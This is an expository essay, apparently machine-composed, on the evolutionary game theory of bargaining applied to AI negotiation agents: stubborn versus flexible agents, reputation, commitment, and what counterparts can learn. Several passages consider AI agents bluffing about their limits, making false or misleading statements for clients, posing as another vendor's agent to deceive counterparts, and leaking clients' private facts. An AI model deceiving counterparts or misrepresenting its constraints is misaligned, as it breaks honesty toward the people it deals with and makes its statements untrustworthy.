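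Around period 23,000, a small group of agents began to demand the entire surplus. They earned a great deal from the many accommodating agents and spread quickly, and both the fair and the accommodating agents disappeared. The greedy agents then had nobody left to exploit, so almost every negotiation failed and average earnings fell close to zero.

After a collapse, the population usually passed through mixes of high and low demands that add up to 1. Accommodating agents do well in such mixes. In the earlier example of agents that demand 70 or 30 out of 100, both types earn 30, while an accommodating newcomer would earn about 47. Accommodating agents can get a market out of this inefficient state, but they also let greedy agents back in, and several collapses may occur in a row. The cycle ended only when a population of fair agents happened to form. In this run, high demands and frequent impasses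 lasted for almost 10,000 periods.

Carpenter's simulations stayed close to the replicator dynamic, but they had no random newcomers. The collapses Dawid and Dermietzel found depend on a steady supply of new types, including some that demand everything. Vendors design their releases and might never offer such an agent.

### How many results each agent sees

The damage in these simulations depends on how agents choose whom to copy. Dawid and Dermietzel let each agent compare the average earnings of the agents in a random group and copy the highest earner. In a market, the size of the group would be the number of other clients' results a client sees before choosing an agent. A public ranking of agents would make that number very large.

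When all agents updated together every 50 periods, those that saw 5 others' results earned 0.297 on average, and those that saw 100 earned 0.46. Every deal was worth 0.5 per side, so about 41% of negotiations failed in the first case and 8% in the second.

With more information, the equal split collapsed more often. If everyone copies the single best performer, a collapse can start when just one agent happens to become accommodating, another happens to start demanding too little, and the two meet before the next update. The whole population may then become accommodating and vulnerable to greedy demands. But the collapses were much shorter, because a population whose agents all switch together soon finds the fair demand and stays there. With less information, a mixture of fair and accommodating agents could build up slowly, and recovery took longer.

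The following table shows how far demands were from an equal split on average, where 0 means that everyone demanded half.

| How agents updated | Saw 5 results | Saw 30 results | Saw 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together, every 50 periods | 0.219 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| All together, every 5 periods | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| Independently, every 50 periods on average | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.083 |
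| Independently, every 5 periods on average | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.041 |

More information brought demands closer to half in every case but one. When agents updated independently and rarely, going from 5 results to 30 made no statistically significant difference, and the average was slightly worse. Clients of negotiation agents probably resemble this case more than the others, since they have no reason to switch on the same day and many will sign contracts for a year or longer. A moderate improvement in information might not help them, though seeing 100 results did cut the deviation from half by about 50% in this case.

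Frequent updating helped when agents saw few results, because they got out of a bad state sooner. It did some harm when all agents saw all the results and updated at the same time, because the entire population could copy an agent that had merely been lucky in five negotiations.

### Later work on which bargaining rules are stable

Ellingsen's accommodating agents respond to their current counterpart. An agent can also respond to earlier negotiations, as a vendor's agent would if the vendor trained it on records of them. Khan studied a large class of rules by which each individual looks at a random sample of recent demands and chooses its own demand in response. The rules can be almost anything, as long as an individual that sees only demands of x responds by demanding either x or 1 − x.

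No population of such rules can keep out every newcomer. The only neutrally stable state is one where everyone demands half. Individuals in that state still respond to the demands they see, but they see only demands of half, so they behave exactly like inflexible fair agents. A client who looked only at their results could not tell the difference until somebody started to demand more.

A small cost of flexibility would make the equal split more stable. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*, assume that rational bargainers pay such a cost, which can be arbitrarily small, for their more sophisticated behavior. Suppose that in the three-type example it costs 0.005 per negotiation to work out what the counterpart will insist on. Accommodating agents then earn less than fair ones unless greedy agents make up more than 2.5% of the market, so they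 no longer spread by drift. With language models, inflexible agents may be the ones that bear the cost, if a vendor has to do extra work to make an agent hold firm.

Other models change who bargains with whom. *Essays on the use of commitment and tough negotiation tactics in bargaining* (Massey, 2014) finds that when either side can turn to someone else, bargainers generally do best by being as tough as everyone else, so populations tend toward uniform behavior rather than a lasting mix. *Bargaining with incomplete information* (Konrad and Morath, 2016) finds that when small populations bargain through take-it-or-leave-it offers, selection favors bargainers that reject some offers that would leave them better off, and fewer trades go through than between rational bargainers.

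### Do agreeable agents invite greedy ones?

Language models have tended to concede easily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people with agents based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Both groups gained about the same overall, but people leaned toward fair exchanges while the agents made concessions to get their proposals accepted. Agents that concede too readily invite exploitation, according to the study. Liang and Xu cite research from 2026 in which language-model agents were more intent on agreement than people were, which made bargaining more efficient but possibly less equal.

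In the three-type example, suppose 70% of agents in a market will accept as little as 0.2 and the other 30% insist on half, so nearly every negotiation ends in an equal split. A vendor that then releases an agent demanding 0.8 can show its first clients average earnings of 0.56, against 0.5 for everyone else. Competitors that copied it would also gain, until impasses between greedy agents eliminated the advantage.

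Agreeable agents differ from Ellingsen's accommodating ones in one respect. If a counterpart asks for only 0.2, an accommodating agent takes the other 0.8, whereas an agent trained to please might offer half. This makes no difference to a greedy agent, whose gains depend on the smallest share that agreeable agents will accept. If they refused anything below 0.4, a greedy newcomer could demand at most 0.6, and it could invade only if more than 83% of agents were agreeable. The client would still lose something with each refusal, so a vendor that judged its agents one negotiation at a time would be inclined to lower the minimum again.

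This assumes that agents recognize an inflexible demand in time to give way to it. Dawid and Dermietzel point out that Ellingsen refers to some kind of truthful communication but does not describe how it works. Suppose accommodating agents recognize a greedy counterpart only some of the time, and otherwise ask for half and get no deal. If they recognize it half the time, a newcomer that demands 0.8 earns at most 0.4 on average, even in a market where everyone else is accommodating. It can invade only if they recognize it more than 62.5% of the time. An agreeable agent therefore encourages greed less if it is slow to notice that its counterpart won't move.

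Agents can also be inflexible because they fail to notice what the other side has committed to. *Evolution in Imperfect Commitment Bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and Pull, 2003) compares a type that neglects the other side's early commitment with one that responds to it strategically. In Ellingsen's model, whether an agent ignores a demand on principle or by oversight makes no difference to the counterpart who made it.

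Software can come close to full recognition. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that the others can read before they respond. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies the replicator dynamic to language-model agents in such games, to see whether deceptive strategies outcompete cooperative ones. But commercial vendors have little reason to publish how much their agents will concede.

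Most negotiation agents will have to rely on what the other side tells them, and communication does not always favor aggressive agents. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applied the replicator dynamic to language-model agents with different personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side can cooperate or exploit the other. When the agents could communicate, selection eliminated the adversarial persona and favored the benevolent one. But players in a repeated game can punish exploitation in later rounds, whereas an accommodating agent in a single negotiation can only take the remaining 0.2 or lose it.

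Talk also lets agents bluff. Massey notes that if an agent that would settle for half can pass itself off as one that insists on 0.8, it has no reason to give up its freedom to back down. Accommodating agents that gave way to every such claim would yield to counterparts that would have accepted an equal split.

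## What the counterpart can see of an agent

As in Schelling's house sale, a stubborn agent gets better terms only if its counterpart learns how stubborn it is and believes it. A supplier that thinks the packaging firm's $8,600 limit is a bluff will hold out for more, and the firm may lose the boxes.

### Toughness that counterparts see only sometimes

In the price example, a seller whose toughness is visible to every buyer earns the most at a toughness of 33.3. Now suppose that buyers see the toughness t in only a fraction p of negotiations. In the others they offer half their value, as they would to a seller with no toughness, and the seller turns down any offer below t. Averaging over both kinds of negotiation gives

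seller's average earnings = 25 + pt/2 − (4 − p)t²/400

which is highest when t = 100p/(4 − p).

| Negotiations in which buyers see the toughness | Best toughness | Seller earns on average | Negotiations that end in impasse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 50% | 14.3 | 26.8 | 21% |
| 25% | 6.7 | 25.4 | 12% |
| 10% | 2.6 | 25.06 | 5% |
| 0% | 0 | 25 | 0% |

The advantage of being tough shrinks even faster than the best level of toughness. When buyers see an agent's toughness in one negotiation out of ten, the best agent earns only 0.06 more than a straightforward one. A client would need results from roughly 400,000 negotiations with each agent to tell this difference from luck, so competition among vendors would hardly favor the tougher agent.

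An agent can also be too tough for its market. An agent with a toughness of 33.3 earns only 23.6 if half of the buyers see its toughness, which is less than the 25 that a straightforward agent earns. It earns more than the straightforward agent only if more than 57% of buyers see its toughness.

The same toughness causes more impasses when it is hidden. A seller with a toughness of 14.3 fails to reach a deal with 14.3% of the buyers who see it and with 28.6% of those who don't. Some buyers in the second group would have paid enough if they had known what the seller required.

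These figures assume that buyers who can't see an agent's toughness also don't expect any. This is reasonable while tough agents are rare, but in a market full of them, buyers would expect every agent to be somewhat tough. Suppose half of the buyers see an agent's toughness and the other half assume it equals the market average of 25. A buyer who values the good at 20 and expects a toughness of 25 will leave without making an offer. A softer seller can't win this buyer back unless the buyer can see that the seller is softer, and the buyers who do see this pay the seller less.

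Under this assumption, any average toughness from 14.3 to 33.3 can persist. In a market that starts with straightforward agents, the average will rise to 14.3 and stop there. But if agents became tougher while everyone could see it, the average would not return to 14.3 after toughness became harder to see.

Heifetz and colleagues also assume that people who can't see a counterpart's bias know how common each bias is. For the two competing firms, the surviving overestimate of the market is 20% if they always see each other's optimism, about 10.5% if they see it half the time, and 2.2% if they see it a tenth of the time.

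In *What to maximize if you must*, each firm sees the other's bias with a random error of limited size. The population still becomes biased, and under some further conditions it settles at the same level of bias as with perfect visibility. The limit on the error matters because it lets firms tell a biased rival from an unbiased one. Rough knowledge of every agent might therefore support more toughness than exact knowledge of a few.

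Counterparts may not need an impression of the agent beforehand. Heifetz and colleagues point out that in an interaction of several rounds, two sides that simply respond to each other's last move can reach the same outcome as two sides that know each other's goals.

### Claims of toughness

If accommodating agents can claim to be stubborn without losing anything by it, counterparts will learn to ignore the claim. Selection then favors agents that pursue their clients' true interest.

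Heifetz and colleagues therefore consider signals that can't be faked without some disadvantage. They borrow an example from the economist Robert Frank, who argued that blushing after a lie can be a credible sign of character. A person who could suppress such automatic reactions would lie more successfully but might also react more slowly to danger.

In the model, each individual has a true bias τ and displays a bias m. The difference between them reduces the individual's payoff by c × (m − τ)². Both the true biases and the displays evolve. In the end everyone exaggerates, and the true bias is 4c/(1 + 4c) times the displayed one, but everyone correctly infers the true bias from the display.

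In the example of the two firms, they overestimate the market by about 16% when c is 1, and act as if they overestimated it by 20%. When c is 0.1, they overestimate it by only 6% but act as if they overestimated it by 22%. When exaggerating is easier, the firms act slightly more biased but have much less real bias.

A vendor could exaggerate in the same way by advertising an agent that never backs down and then selling one that does. This hurts the vendor only if somebody compares the advertising with the agent's behavior. If nobody does, counterparts have no reason to believe the advertising.

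### When visible goals lead to efficient outcomes

In the price example, visible toughness leaves both sides poorer. Yet Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, whose work Heifetz and colleagues discuss, found that when individuals can see each other's goals, a stable outcome must be efficient. In their symmetric games, an efficient outcome gives two individuals the highest payoff they can get by acting alike. Mutual betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, is not stable, because a population that pursues its own payoffs can be invaded by newcomers with other goals.

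Such newcomers can succeed by treating their own kind better than others. In the price example, suppose that the agents on both sides have a toughness of 25 and earn 18.75 each. A vendor then releases an agent, for both buyers and sellers, that keeps a toughness of 25 against ordinary agents but lowers it against copies of itself. It earns 18.75 against ordinary agents and 25 against its copies, so it does better than the ordinary agents no matter how rare it is at first, and impasses disappear as it spreads.

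The models in which toughness survives exclude newcomers that are softer only with their own kind. In those models, an agent's type is a single number that applies to every counterpart, so an agent that is softer with its own kind is also softer with tough agents and loses money to them. And where buyers and sellers evolve separately, a new kind of seller has no buyers of its own kind to cooperate with. Counterparts can see each other's goals both in the models where toughness survives and in those where it doesn't, but the results differ because the models allow different types.

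A vendor that serves both sides of a market could build a conditional agent of this kind. Its agents would need a reliable way to recognize each other, such as a cryptographic signature from the vendor. Otherwise a competitor could release a seller's agent that posed as one of them but kept a toughness of 33.3. It would earn 33.3 from every friendly buyer's agent it deceived.

If goals are hidden, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the game with true payoffs. This rules out any bias that hurts the individual, but not tough behavior such as the mix of demands for 70 and 30, which is an equilibrium of the Nash demand game. If goals are visible only some of the time, efficiency and equilibrium can conflict, and there may be no stable outcome.

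### Who moves first

Toughness doesn't help an agent that can only accept or reject an offer unless the proposer can see it. Suppose $1,000 is at stake and proposers offer $300 because most responders will accept it. A responder that rejects anything below $400 gets nothing, while an ordinary responder gets $300. If the proposer could see the commitment, it would offer $400 and keep $600. This is why, when proposers can't see the commitment, selection eliminates tough responders in the ultimatum game of *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*.

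Toughness fares better in demand games, as the same paper showed with a two-stage version. In the ordinary Nash demand game, an agent gains by demanding 70 whenever its counterpart happens to demand 30, whether or not the counterpart knew of the agent's demand beforehand. Hidden toughness is therefore more likely to last among agents that submit simultaneous bids than among agents that answer final offers.

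Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested the effect of visibility in an experiment with people. A proposer offered a division of 12 euros, and a responder set the smallest amount they would accept. If the offer was below that minimum, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the proposer could not see the minimum. In another, the proposer saw it before making an offer, and the responder could no longer lower it.

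If both players cared only about money, the proposer would take all 12 euros in the first version, and the responder would insist on 10 in the second. But responders with a visible minimum usually asked for about half. When both players could commit before the offer, both again chose about half. In later rounds, almost all negotiations with visible commitments succeeded, but hidden minimums still caused many failures.

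Visible firmness prevented impasses in this experiment, but it causes them in the price example. One likely reason is that the players knew exactly how much they were dividing, so responders could choose a minimum that the proposer could meet. A seller who doesn't know how much the buyer values the item can't do this. The responders' restraint, which Chlaß and Miettinen found consistent with reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity, also helped. A vendor that trained an agent only to earn as much as possible would have no reason to expect the same restraint from it.

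### Sending a stubborn agent

Schelling's idea of committing through an agent applies widely. According to *What to maximize if you must*, a player can gain in almost every game from a delegate whose goals differ from its own, as long as the other side can see those goals. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which people bargained through delegates. When the other side could see a delegate's incentives, the delegate benefited the player who sent it, whether proposer or responder.

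Hidden instructions don't have this effect. If the supplier can't see what the packaging firm has told its agent, its offers won't depend on those instructions. The firm then does best to let the agent accept any price up to the true limit of $9,000. A supplier that understands this will expect the agent to have that limit, even if the agent claims it can't go above $8,600.

Showing the supplier the instructions isn't enough either if the firm can change them later. The firm wants the supplier to see a limit of $8,600, but it would also want to raise the limit if the supplier turned out to need $8,700. A supplier that expects this can hold out for more.

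The effect of a commitment therefore depends on how much a party would lose by withdrawing it. Chlaß and Miettinen trace this point through work by Crawford and by Ellingsen and Miettinen. If both sides know how large that loss would be and can choose whether to back down, they typically reach a deal, and commitment affects only how they divide the surplus. If chance partly determines whether a commitment holds, both sides may end up stuck with incompatible demands.

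In Dutta's model, the cost of backing down grows with the size of the concession. Suppose two sides have one round to agree on how to divide $1,000, and each loses $1.50 for every dollar it concedes. If both demand $650, a side that gives in must concede $300. It would receive $350 but lose $450, so it would rather have no deal. If its counterpart had demanded only $550, it would receive $450 and lose $300 by giving in, so it would accept. A more moderate demand makes it easier for the other side to back down.

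If conceding costs only 10 cents per dollar, a side that gives in to a demand of $650 keeps $320, so its own demand for $650 hardly commits it. An AI agent may be in this position by default, since it loses nothing by changing its mind, and its client may be able to change its limit with a single message.

People don't always choose the strongest commitment available. In a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen also describe, responders chose a minimum and a penalty for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the minimum credible. But many responders chose a penalty so low that they would still have gained by backing down.

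### What counterparts can learn about an AI agent

A counterpart may know an agent's vendor and underlying model, and can infer something from them about how the agent usually bargains. The counterpart could even subscribe to the same agent and bargain with it thousands of times before the real negotiation, which it could never do with a human negotiator. This would show how tough the vendor's agents usually are, and Heifetz and Segev's model requires about that much visibility.

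A vendor whose agent doesn't back down gains by publishing proof of it, because counterparts will then give way sooner. A vendor of accommodating agents would rather publish nothing. But if outsiders can verify what vendors publish, counterparts may conclude that a vendor that publishes nothing has an agent that yields.

A counterpart learns less from a vendor's name because the client also instructs the agent. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when clients should describe themselves honestly to their own agents. The most a client can gain by misreporting is how much better off it would be with the best action any report could get from the agent than with the action an honest report gets. Honesty is therefore best only if no other report would lead the agent to an action that is better for the client.

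In one of Dube's examples, an agent may bid at most 40% of the value its client reports, although the best bid would be 50%. The client can get that bid by overstating the value by 25%. Dube imposed this kind of cap on language models from five providers. With every model, honest clients would have done better by inflating their reports.

Clients could correct for built-in toughness in the same way. Suppose a vendor's agents are known to subtract $400 from whatever limit a client gives them. If the packaging firm doesn't want to risk losing the boxes, it can report a limit of $9,400, and the agent will accept anything up to the true limit of $9,000. A supplier that knows only the vendor's reputation will overestimate how tough this agent is. If many clients inflate their limits this way, suppliers will stop responding to the reputation.

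#### Leaks

Agents also reveal private information by accident. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a counterpart could learn from an agent's reply. They gave agents tasks such as bargaining, along with private facts the other side could exploit. A second model that had not seen these facts then tried to infer them from the reply. The leakage score is the share of the private facts this model recovered, with more weight on the more damaging ones.

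| Model | Leakage before loyalty training | Leakage after loyalty training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% |

In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget and lease constraints. Developers usually train models to be helpful and honest, but a candid answer to a seller's question about price can weaken the buyer's position. Huang and colleagues trained three small models by rewarding progress on the client's task and penalizing leaks. The models then leaked much less and did somewhat better at their tasks. Their remaining leaks often came from volunteering supporting details.

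Simply telling a model to be loyal was less reliable. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's leakage to 19% but made almost no difference to Marin-8B, and Claude Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more with the instruction.

A leak can help or hurt a stubborn agent's client, depending on what the supplier learns. If the supplier learns that the agent has firm instructions to stop at $8,600, it can see that the agent is tough, which helps the client. If the supplier learns that the firm can afford $9,000, it has a reason to hold out and hope that the firm will change the instructions. The leakage scores count damaging disclosures, so they don't show how often an agent reveals something that would make its refusals more convincing.

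The firm can prevent the second kind of leak by telling the agent only about the $8,600 limit. The agent then can't reveal the true limit or use it. This makes its refusals more credible, but the firm will lose the boxes if the supplier really needs $8,700, unless somebody intervenes.

#### Bluffs

Counterparts in the theoretical models ignore claims that anyone can make without consequence, but AI agents sometimes act on them. Huang and colleagues tested whether agents shown manipulative material would stick to the decision that the genuine evidence supported. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 88% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 84% and Qwen3-4B in 54%. GPT-5.5 changed some of its financial recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and false urgency.

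These tests covered investments, shopping and other advice, so they don't show how often an agent would fall for a false final offer. But if bluffing works on AI counterparts, a vendor can get better prices without making its agent stubborn. The agent can claim that $8,600 is its limit and still accept $8,700 if the supplier won't go lower. Selection would then favor agents that bluff well, and fewer negotiations would fail than with agents that actually refuse to go past their stated limits.

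The agents in the study rarely lied to protect their clients. Huang and colleagues checked samples of 500 replies from each of the small models, before and after training, and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of them. A vendor that rewarded its agents only for better prices might see more such statements.

#### Overrides and proof

A supplier has less reason to give way to an agent if it can appeal to the client. Requiring a person to approve the agent's deals does not always make this possible, since the approver may never see the deals the agent turned down. But if the supplier can call the purchasing manager, it may wait for the agent to refuse and then call. The manager would often be glad to get the boxes for $8,700, so the agent's limit would be credible only if the firm forbade such exceptions.

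To prove that a limit is final, the client would have to show that neither the client nor the vendor can change it during the negotiation. A neutral platform could lock the agent's instructions and confirm to the supplier that they set a limit of $8,600. The supplier would also need to know that the client couldn't start again with another agent.

Dube's analysis assumes that a platform will run the mechanism and the agents it has published, and leaves open how to certify that an agent serves its client. It does give a way to measure from samples whether clients gain by misreporting to an agent, and to keep that measurement up to date as the vendor changes the model. The work needed for each update depends on how far the agent's behavior has moved, so frequent small releases need not add much work.

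A supplier could use similar sampling to learn how tough an agent is, but only one with enough at stake would find it worthwhile. A large supplier that negotiates with the same vendor's agent every day might test each new release. A small supplier that fills one order a year probably wouldn't, so it would bargain with a stubborn agent much as it does with any other.

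## Reputation when stubborn agents cannot be told apart

A supplier that knows nothing about an agent beforehand can still learn from the negotiation. Each time the agent turns down a reasonable offer, the supplier has more reason to think the agent will never accept one. But an agent that would settle for less can also turn down offers to look stubborn.

Economists study this problem as reputational bargaining. In their models, stubborn agents always demand the same share and accept nothing less, like the inflexible agents in Ellingsen's model. Flexible agents want the best deal they can get and may give in at any time. Unlike Ellingsen's accommodating agents, they can't see which type they are facing.

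### When only one side might be stubborn

The game theorist Roger Myerson published the basic result in a 1991 textbook. Suppose a buyer's agent demands 70% of the surplus. The seller thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent is stubborn, and the buyer's side knows that the seller is flexible. Myerson showed that if both sides are patient, a flexible buyer can get close to 70% by acting stubborn, even if delay hurts the buyer more than the seller.

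*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) explains why there is a latest time at which the seller will give in. A seller that refuses 30% must expect the buyer to back down soon, since otherwise waiting would be a waste. If the buyer doesn't back down, the seller has to raise its estimate of the probability that the buyer is stubborn. This can happen only a limited number of times before the seller is convinced and gives in.

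Shortly before that time, the seller would keep waiting only if it thought the buyer very likely to back down in the little time left. The same reasoning applies again to the last part of that remaining time, and so on over shorter and shorter periods. Each further wait requires another large chance that the buyer backs down, and these chances soon add up to more than the 99% probability that the buyer is flexible. If the two sides can make offers often enough, the seller therefore has no reason to wait and gives in almost immediately, while still nearly certain that the buyer is only pretending to be stubborn.

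### A contest of waiting

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, extended this to negotiations in which either side might be stubborn. An agent that lowers its demand even slightly shows that it is flexible. Like Myerson's seller, it soon has to accept everything the other side wants. Flexible agents therefore either repeat their original demand or give in completely, and the talks become a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to give in.

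Suppose both sides demand the same share α, which is more than half, and a deal loses value at a rate r per period. The loss might be interest, or it might reflect the chance that the client will no longer need the goods. A flexible agent that gives in now gets 1 − α. If it waits for a short time dt instead, it loses r(1 − α)dt. But the other side gives in during that time with probability λdt, which raises the agent's share from 1 − α to α, a gain of 2α − 1. In equilibrium the loss and the expected gain are equal:

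r(1 − α) = λ(2α − 1), so λ = r(1 − α) / (2α − 1)

If waiting were worse than giving in, both flexible sides would give in at once, and either could then do better by holding out a moment longer. If waiting were better, neither would give in, so waiting would gain them nothing.

With r at 10% and demands of 0.6, λ is 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 0.2. Only flexible agents ever give in, so the longer an agent holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. If that probability starts at 1%, it rises to about 7% after 10 periods and 55% after 20. After 23 periods, only stubborn agents are still holding out.

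| Each side demands | Concession rate per period (λ) | Average wait for a deal | Longest wait for a deal | Flexible agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.5 periods | 23 periods | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.075 | 6.7 periods | 61 periods | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.033 | 15 periods | 138 periods | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.0125 | 40 periods | 368 periods | 0.1 |

On average, a flexible agent gets only what it would have received by giving in at the start, because the losses from delay exactly offset the gains from sometimes winning the contest. Delay wastes a fifth of the surplus when both sides demand 0.6 of it, and three-fifths when both demand 0.8.

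Faster or more patient agents would lose just as much. If r fell to 1%, λ would fall to 0.02, and the two sides would wait ten times as long. Abreu and Gul proved that, as long as both sides can make offers often, the details of the procedure, including exactly how often they make them, don't affect the outcome once both have made their initial demands.

The loss does not depend on stubborn agents being common, either. If only one agent in a million were stubborn, λ would be the same and flexible agents demanding 0.6 would still expect 0.4 each, though the longest wait would grow to 69 periods. Almost all of the delay comes from flexible agents waiting for each other.

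### Why a smaller demand can earn more

Suppose one agent demands 0.6 and the other demands 0.8, and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn. The first agent's concession rate is then r(1 − 0.6) ÷ (0.6 + 0.8 − 1), or 10% per period, and the second agent's is 5%. The first has to concede faster because its demand leaves more for its counterpart, which therefore loses more by waiting. Because the first agent concedes faster, each period it holds out strengthens its reputation more. It would take 46 periods to convince the other side that it is stubborn, while the agent demanding 0.8 would need 92.

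In equilibrium, both agents must become sure at the same moment that the other is stubborn, because a flexible agent gives up as soon as it is sure, and neither would concede just before the other was due to give up. The agent demanding 0.8 can convince the other in time only if most flexible agents making that demand give in immediately, so that those who hold out look more stubborn. The agent demanding 0.8 gives in at the start with 90% probability. The agent demanding 0.6 therefore expects 0.56, while a flexible agent demanding 0.8 expects 0.4.

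This advantage grows as stubborn agents become rarer, because the contest lasts longer and the difference in rates has more time to add up. If stubborn agents are vanishingly rare but cover a wide enough range of demands, Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears. Equally patient sides then split the surplus equally, while a side twice as impatient as the other gets a third. Reputation can therefore lead flexible agents toward moderate demands, but only if counterparts believe an agent might be stubborn about one.

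### Why selection keeps stubborn agents

A flexible agent can do everything a stubborn one does and can also give in when that is better, but the option to give in adds little. When both sides demand 0.6 of the surplus, it matters only if the counterpart is stubborn, which happens 1% of the time. The flexible agent then gets 0.4 after 23 periods, when a deal is worth a tenth of its original value. The advantage is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.0004 of the surplus, which is 40 cents in a negotiation over $1,000. If flexibility costs more than that, the stubborn agent does better.

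Abreu and Sethi's evolutionary model centers on a cost of flexibility, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. All agents value agreements in the same way and meet at random. A population is stable if all its types earn the same and if, after a few newcomers of another type arrive, the existing types earn more than the population average. Under these conditions, every stable population includes stubborn agents.

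If all agents were flexible and split every surplus equally, a newcomer that insisted on half would get the same deals without paying for flexibility, so it would earn more. This newcomer is stubborn but not greedy. The theorem guarantees that some stubborn agents survive, but not that they demand more than half.

Only some combinations of stubborn agents can survive together. If some demand a share α, others must demand 1 − α, or greedier newcomers could move in. In a market with stubborn demands of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, a newcomer that insists on 0.8 can't make a deal with the agents that insist on 0.3. Fanning and Wolitzky report that for any α above half, a stable population can consist of only these two stubborn types, together with flexible agents if flexibility is cheap enough.

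The table shows the mixes in which all types earn the same if each negotiation is over how to split $1,000, flexibility costs $5, flexible agents imitate the higher demand, and two agents with low demands split the remainder equally.

| Stubborn demands | Stubborn, high demand | Stubborn, low demand | Flexible | Each earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1% | 50% | 49% | $495 |
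| 0.6 and 0.4 | 5% | 5% | 90% | $405 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 17% | 3% | 80% | $305 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 39% | 2% | 59% | $205 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 71% | 1% | 28% | $105 |

A 2001 version of the model by Abreu and Sethi shows the same pattern. Stable outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of the whole surplus, and stubborn agents are most common at the two extremes. So selection keeps some stubborn agents in the market, but it doesn't determine whether clients get $495 or $105.

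Friedman and Singh (2006), in *Equilibrium Vengeance*, independently used nearly the same idea of stability to explain why people take revenge even when it hurts them. They describe it as an extension of the equal-profit condition in competitive markets, where firms enter, leave or switch until no type of business earns more than another. Vendors that are free to copy each other's agents would probably behave in a similar way.

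### Is flexibility more expensive for an AI agent?

A script that repeats one demand costs almost nothing to run, while a reasoning model uses computing power at each step to read every message and try to work out whether the counterpart is bluffing. A cost difference of even 5 cents on a $1,000 surplus would be enough for the theorem to apply. In the market with stubborn demands of 0.7 and 0.3, about 2.4% of agents would then insist on 0.7. Everyone would still earn only about $300, because the flexible agents would keep imitating them.

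The script's lower cost matters only if it affects which agents spread. If clients pay the same fee for both kinds of agent and compare only the deals, they have no reason to prefer the script, but the vendor does because it keeps the savings. Stubborn agents could then spread because they are cheaper to supply and so more profitable for vendors.

Many negotiations are too complicated for a script, though. A packaging supplier might ask about delivery dates or propose a longer contract, so the firm's vendor needs a language model just to hold the conversation. Making that model flexible about price adds little to the cost. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, presents a framework that penalizes strategies for complexity. Strategies that work out what to do compete with simpler ones that commit to an action.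 The more complex strategies' success depends partly on how they economize across different kinds of decisions, much as the vendor does by using one model for both conversation and pricing.

If it takes the vendor extra work to make an agent hold firm, Abreu and Sethi's argument that stubborn agents survive no longer applies. Their condition that flexibility takes more work than holding firm fits simple purchases of standard goods, where price is the only issue, better than contracts with many terms.

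### People imitate stubborn computers

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Two players named their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, the players entered a waiting contest. Either could give in at any moment, but neither could change their demand. In some sessions, a player's counterpart could be a person or a computer committed to a fixed demand, and the player didn't know which. In the control sessions, everyone faced another person.

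People made the computer's demand more often when they might be facing the computer, evidently because they understood that they could gain by being mistaken for it. A few stubborn machines were therefore enough to make some people bargain harder. Embrey and colleagues also found signs of the complementary types that Abreu and Sethi's theory requires. But many people still demanded half, and the contests lasted longer than the model predicts.

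People also haggle, which flexible agents in the model never do. In bargaining experiments from the 1970s that Fanning and Wolitzky describe, players could lower their demands a little without having to give in completely. If an AI agent's counterparts are equally forgiving, it can make small concessions and still be taken seriously. The model would then overstate how long flexible agents hold out.

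### Stubborn agents with a choice of demand

Abreu and Gul take the stubborn types as given. An agent that is stubborn by accident, such as an old script with one price written into it, fits this assumption. A vendor that builds a stubborn agent on purpose chooses what the agent will insist on, and can base that choice on how counterparts are likely to react.

In the model in *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025), stubborn players choose their initial demand and can't give in afterward. If they are rare, any feasible payoff is possible in equilibrium, so almost nothing can be predicted. In Abreu and Gul's model, rarity led to a single efficient outcome.

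In one of Sanktjohanser's examples, each player has a 10% chance of being stubborn, and stubborn and flexible players alike choose at random between demanding a third of the surplus and demanding four-fifths. Two players who each demand a third agree immediately. If one demands a third and the other four-fifths, the greedier player gives in at once about 72% of the time. Flexible players can expect about 0.37 of the surplus each. The same population could also settle on demands of one half and get 0.5 each, or on demands for the whole surplus and get nothing.

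Players in the bad equilibria don't gain by switching to a more sensible demand, because their counterparts treat an unfamiliar demand as a sign of flexibility and refuse to give in. The stubborn types in Abreu and Gul's model make their demands whatever others think, so this punishment doesn't deter them. The model makes a definite prediction only because it assumes such types.

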